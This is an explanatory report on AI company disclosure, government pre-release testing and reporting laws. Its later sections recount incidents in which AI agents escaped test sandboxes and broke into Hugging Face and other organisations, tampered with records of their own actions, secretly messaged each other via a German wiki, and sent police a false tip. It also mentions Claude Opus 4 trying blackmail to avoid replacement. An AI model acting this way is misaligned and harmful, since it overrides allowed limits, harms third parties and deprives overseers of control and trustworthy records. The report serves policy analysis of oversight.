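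The main drawback for developers is delay. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, waiting the full 30 days costs $150 million. If the developer skips the review and the government then takes the model off the market for two and a half weeks, as it did with Fable 5, the developer loses about $88 million. On these figures, even a developer that was certain of such a ban would lose less money by skipping the review.

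Developers take part anyway, so the example must leave something out. A ban could last much longer than Anthropic's did, and customers are likely to be angrier about losing a model they have built a product on than about waiting longer for a new one. The review may also take less than 30 days or overlap with tests the developer would have run regardless. OpenAI planned two more weeks of its own testing while GPT-5.6 was available only to selected partners.

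Neither the agreements nor the order sets a legal penalty for a developer that refuses. But when Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Those tools come close to a legal backstop, but they depend on an untested reading of export law and on who is in office.

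Unlike the FAA with pilots, the government has not offered developers immunity. The June order protects developers' trade secrets but does not promise that officials will refrain from acting on test results. Such a promise would make little sense, because the point of testing a model before release is to be able to act on a bad result. But without it, developers have a reason to submit only nearly finished models and withhold worrying early versions.

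Clear rules about what happens after a bad result would reduce that worry without taking away the government's power to act. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, also objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expects more rules on the release of powerful models, but told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. If the court hearing the case against the June letter decides that the department exceeded its powers, developers will have much less to fear from refusing a test.

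## What AI companies have disclosed, and which promises they kept

The testing agreements let officials examine some models, but governments still depend on AI companies to tell them about most of what happens inside the companies. Developers have promised since 2023 to be open about safety, and researchers have tried to check whether they kept that promise. In 2026 several developers also had to decide what to disclose after their models broke into other organisations' computers, because no American law clearly required them to report the break-ins.

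### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the safety tests they had run, except for details too dangerous to publish. They also promised to work towards sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments did not specify which officials to tell, or how soon.

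The White House commitments also covered fewer models than they seemed to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the best in the industry at the time. The September version compared models with each company's own best instead. A company could therefore release a cheaper, slightly weaker model without having to report on it.

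In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests for severe risks and when it would stop developing a model. The companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but they were supposed to give trusted bodies, such as their own governments, more than they published. Four more companies signed later. The deadline was February 2025, and about a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by that spring.

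Most of the big developers had reportedly not yet given Britain's institute the early access they had agreed to, so there was already reason to doubt such promises. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### How well the companies scored

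The White House study turned the eight commitments into a detailed list of criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on it, and 11 companies scored zero.

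A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of how a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and may reasonably not want to tell thieves how. Scores for the commitment to share information with governments have a similar problem. A developer that privately sends officials ten worrying test results will probably score lower than one that sends none but publishes a page about its close cooperation with government. The study is therefore a poor test of whether companies kept their promises, though it is a fair test of whether outsiders can verify them.

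*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether they disclosed how they acquired training data, how much computing power they used and what effects their models had after release. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

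OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments but scored below average on the index. These results don't conflict much, because the commitments are mostly about safety, while the index gives credit for training details that OpenAI treats as commercial secrets. IBM disclosed nearly everything on the index's list and stayed in business, though it has less to lose from disclosure because it is not competing to build the most powerful model.

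The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including the two that scored lowest. Scores also depend on what companies disclose when the researchers ask them for information. In the previous edition, developers responded with new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) says that seven companies submitted their own reports that year, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A low score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to submit a report.

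Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting the effects of their models. It warned that both voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly send information to officials in private. That may be good for regulators, but it makes public scores a worse guide to what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anyone can check this, since the companies published both the old promises and the new ones.

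### Test reports that came late or not at all

The promise to publish a test report with each important model is the easiest to check, because the release date is public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short first safety report on it three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental. This is a weak excuse, because the public was already using the model, and an experimental model is, if anything, more likely to have faults that users should know about.

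In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. This was probably consistent with the White House commitments, which defined the models they covered narrowly, but it left OpenAI to decide which of its models were important enough to report on. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which it called the world's most intelligent model, and published a safety report about six weeks later. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had promised a safety framework and some openness about following it, but not a report with every model.

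A company can also publish a report on time but leave something out. In October 2025, Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to do serious harm. The company explained, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real situations. Leaving out an unreliable result is sensible, and Anthropic told readers what it had left out and why, but they would have learned more if it had published the numbers with the same warning.

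Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario, had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and the finding made headlines around the world. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, argued that people should hear about such behaviour and get help understanding what it means. A developer that had never run the test would have had nothing to report and no bad headlines, a practical example of Polinsky and Shavell's worry about discouraging tests.

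### When OpenAI knew, and whom it told

The incidents of 2026 tested whether companies would be open about accidents, whose timing they do not choose. The most serious began during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Between 8 and 13 July, AI agents built on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the attack, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

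*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led it to check its own systems. It found evidence implicating its agents on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

By OpenAI's timeline, the company was slow to notice the intrusion but disclosed it publicly within about a day of finding the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* makes the company look slow to disclose because it counts from the intrusion itself, on 11 July. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) still gave itself a little too much credit by saying its security team had discovered the activity internally, since the alert came three days after Hugging Face had announced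 the attack.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, said in a letter to the company that its agents had first crossed the internet boundary on 26 May. He added that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests had continued both times. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

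OpenAI told law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, according to a spokesperson quoted by KQED. It published little at first. By 29 July, when Hugging Face released a detailed technical report, OpenAI had added only a list of seven points, which Forlini (2026) complained about in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Other AI executives had already called for more disclosure. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups it had asked to investigate.

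The outside analysis is the best published evidence about the agents, since the researchers saw about 1,300 transcripts, but it is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and responded. They looked only at events from 26 June to 13 July, although the first warning signs came in May. (Forlini gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July.) Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said the report did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. OpenAI decided what the researchers could ask, which a regulator with the power to demand information would not have allowed.

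OpenAI had also kept at least one incident to itself. In May its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to leave each other messages. The public learned of this from Reuters in early September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI had mentioned in July that its models had got into a few accounts during other tests, and it said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but the wiki incident resembled the beginning of that attack, so it was relevant to whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI had been prompt about the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face had already announced that one, and few outsiders had noticed the wiki incident.

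### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed similar incidents at about the same time.

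Kwon predicted roughly this behaviour from managers after bad news comes out elsewhere. In its report, Anthropic praises OpenAI for publishing, then lists how its own incidents differed, including that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake rather than broken out of a sealed environment. Still, Anthropic deserves more credit than this explanation suggests, because it could probably have kept the intrusions secret. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them.

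In its report, Anthropic says it told the affected organisations and the contractor that ran the tests, but it does not mention telling any government body. Casar asked the company whether it had disclosed such events to a government body. On 2 September Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not answered this in its reply, or said how often its models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year. Anthropic later searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a September report covering four incidents.

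On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the company told those affected | When it told the public |
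|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Claude at three organisations | From April | 27 July, with difficulty reaching one | 30 July |
| Claude's false tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 7 October | 9 October |

The false tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and never passed it to detectives. But the police found out 81 days after it arrived and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's review in July had covered only cybersecurity tests, the area where a rival had just had an accident, so it would not have found a tip from a different kind of exercise.

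By October Anthropic was telling the government more. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies and notified each agency. The White House then issued a directive to AI companies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes it as an instruction to companies to secure their systems, while *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes it as a requirement to report. A voluntary disclosure led within a day to new demands on every developer, including those that had disclosed nothing.

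### What the law now requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure. California's SB 53 was the first such state law, and New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. The EU's AI Act is broader, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
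| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What must go to a public body | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models | Critical safety incidents | Notice that a model is powerful enough to carry extra duties, serious incidents, and documents on request |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
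| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with sales of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, while California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach that figure.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model of the largest kind, so a three-week delay like Google's could now break the law for a model that large. Developers can still decide how much detail to give about their tests, and none of the three laws requires them to let American officials test a model before release.

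The state laws cover few incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Three categories require actual harm, at minimum an injury to a person. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring, "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

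Jonathan Snow, an official at the California office that receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, this is because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. Writing in July, they also thought it uncertain whether the agents had deceived anyone. The outside analysis published after Snow spoke found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, which makes it much easier to argue that they had. People can still reasonably disagree about whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law meant to inform officials about new dangers works badly if the company must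 first decide how dangerous the incident was.

Wider definitions alone would not have made the companies disclose sooner. OpenAI went public a day after it found the evidence, and Anthropic six days after it found its three incidents, both well within California's 15 days. The long delays came before the companies knew what had happened. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a developer that seldom checks its records has longer to report. Similarly, carmakers that collect little data from their cars have fewer crashes to report to NHTSA. An earlier bill by Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, would have required annual outside audits, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024. Audits might have found the gaps in monitoring, though an annual one could easily have come too late for agents that first got out in May.

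In Europe, companies that sign the code promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they put it on the market. They also promise to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still follow the law and show in some other way that it complies.

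The research exemption may matter more than the code. The AI Act does not cover research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exemption also fits the research prototype that led the attack better than it fits GPT-5.6, which was also involved. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype, but it had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, while the attack was under way.

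### Whether the laws changed what companies disclose

The clearest change is in Europe, where the European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before it gained its enforcement powers. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Unlike Casar, who could only write again, the Commission could insist on answers. By early December it was still studying the replies, and Stanciuc reports that it could open formal investigations that month or in January, which could lead to fines. Both the voluntary documents and the compulsory replies are private, so outsiders can't tell how much more the companies disclosed under compulsion.

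Less information is public in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The state will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027. A summary that lists none could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies did not report.

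SB 53 did not cover any of the disclosures about agents in the summer of 2026, so they can't be directly credited to the law. It may have helped indirectly, for example by making companies set up procedures for handling incidents, but that effect is hard to separate from the pressure of Hugging Face's announcement or of the new European regulatory powers due days later.

### Reasons for holding back

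Developers give security as their main reason for withholding details. Anthropic said it could not release most transcripts of its three incidents without exposing the organisations its models had broken into. It promised one lightly edited transcript and was discussing full access for METR. Security is a good reason to withhold the victims' names and the weaknesses in their systems, but a weaker reason to withhold everything else. Casar objected that Anthropic wanted people to believe its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents, while withholding the records needed to check this. Independent reviewers can settle such a question without publishing the records, provided the company doesn't limit what they may conclude.

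A detailed account of an attack could also teach others to repeat it, but that risk cannot explain all the gaps. OpenAI's August report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and the company did not respond when Forlini asked about this. Arnold and Llerena list those instructions among the facts outsiders most need, because they would show whether the agents had been pushed towards cheating or had started by themselves. Hugging Face had more reason than anyone to fear a repeat, but it published parts of the code involved. As the victim, it had no conduct of its own to defend.

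Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is a fair reason to keep training methods private but a much weaker one for withholding the date of an accident or the name of the agency they told. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping reports to officials confidential and letting companies combine them and leave out names. Leaving out names would protect companies' identities less well than it protects pilots', because there are only a few leading developers and an expert could often guess which one had the accident.

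Fear of scrutiny may be the most important reason companies don't disclose, though it is the one they mention least. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, developers that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. After their disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic received letters from Congress and requests from the EU, and California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI attack. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had revealed nothing similar, which did not mean nothing had happened. Meta soon came forward. The others may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked, and the public had no way to tell.

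A rule that covered every developer would remove that disadvantage, and OpenAI now wants one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has asked the state to widen SB 53. Fortune (2026) raised the suspicion that stricter rules would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which can less easily afford to comply. That concern is a reason to exempt small developers from the more expensive duties, but large ones should still have to report when their models have broken into somebody else's computers.
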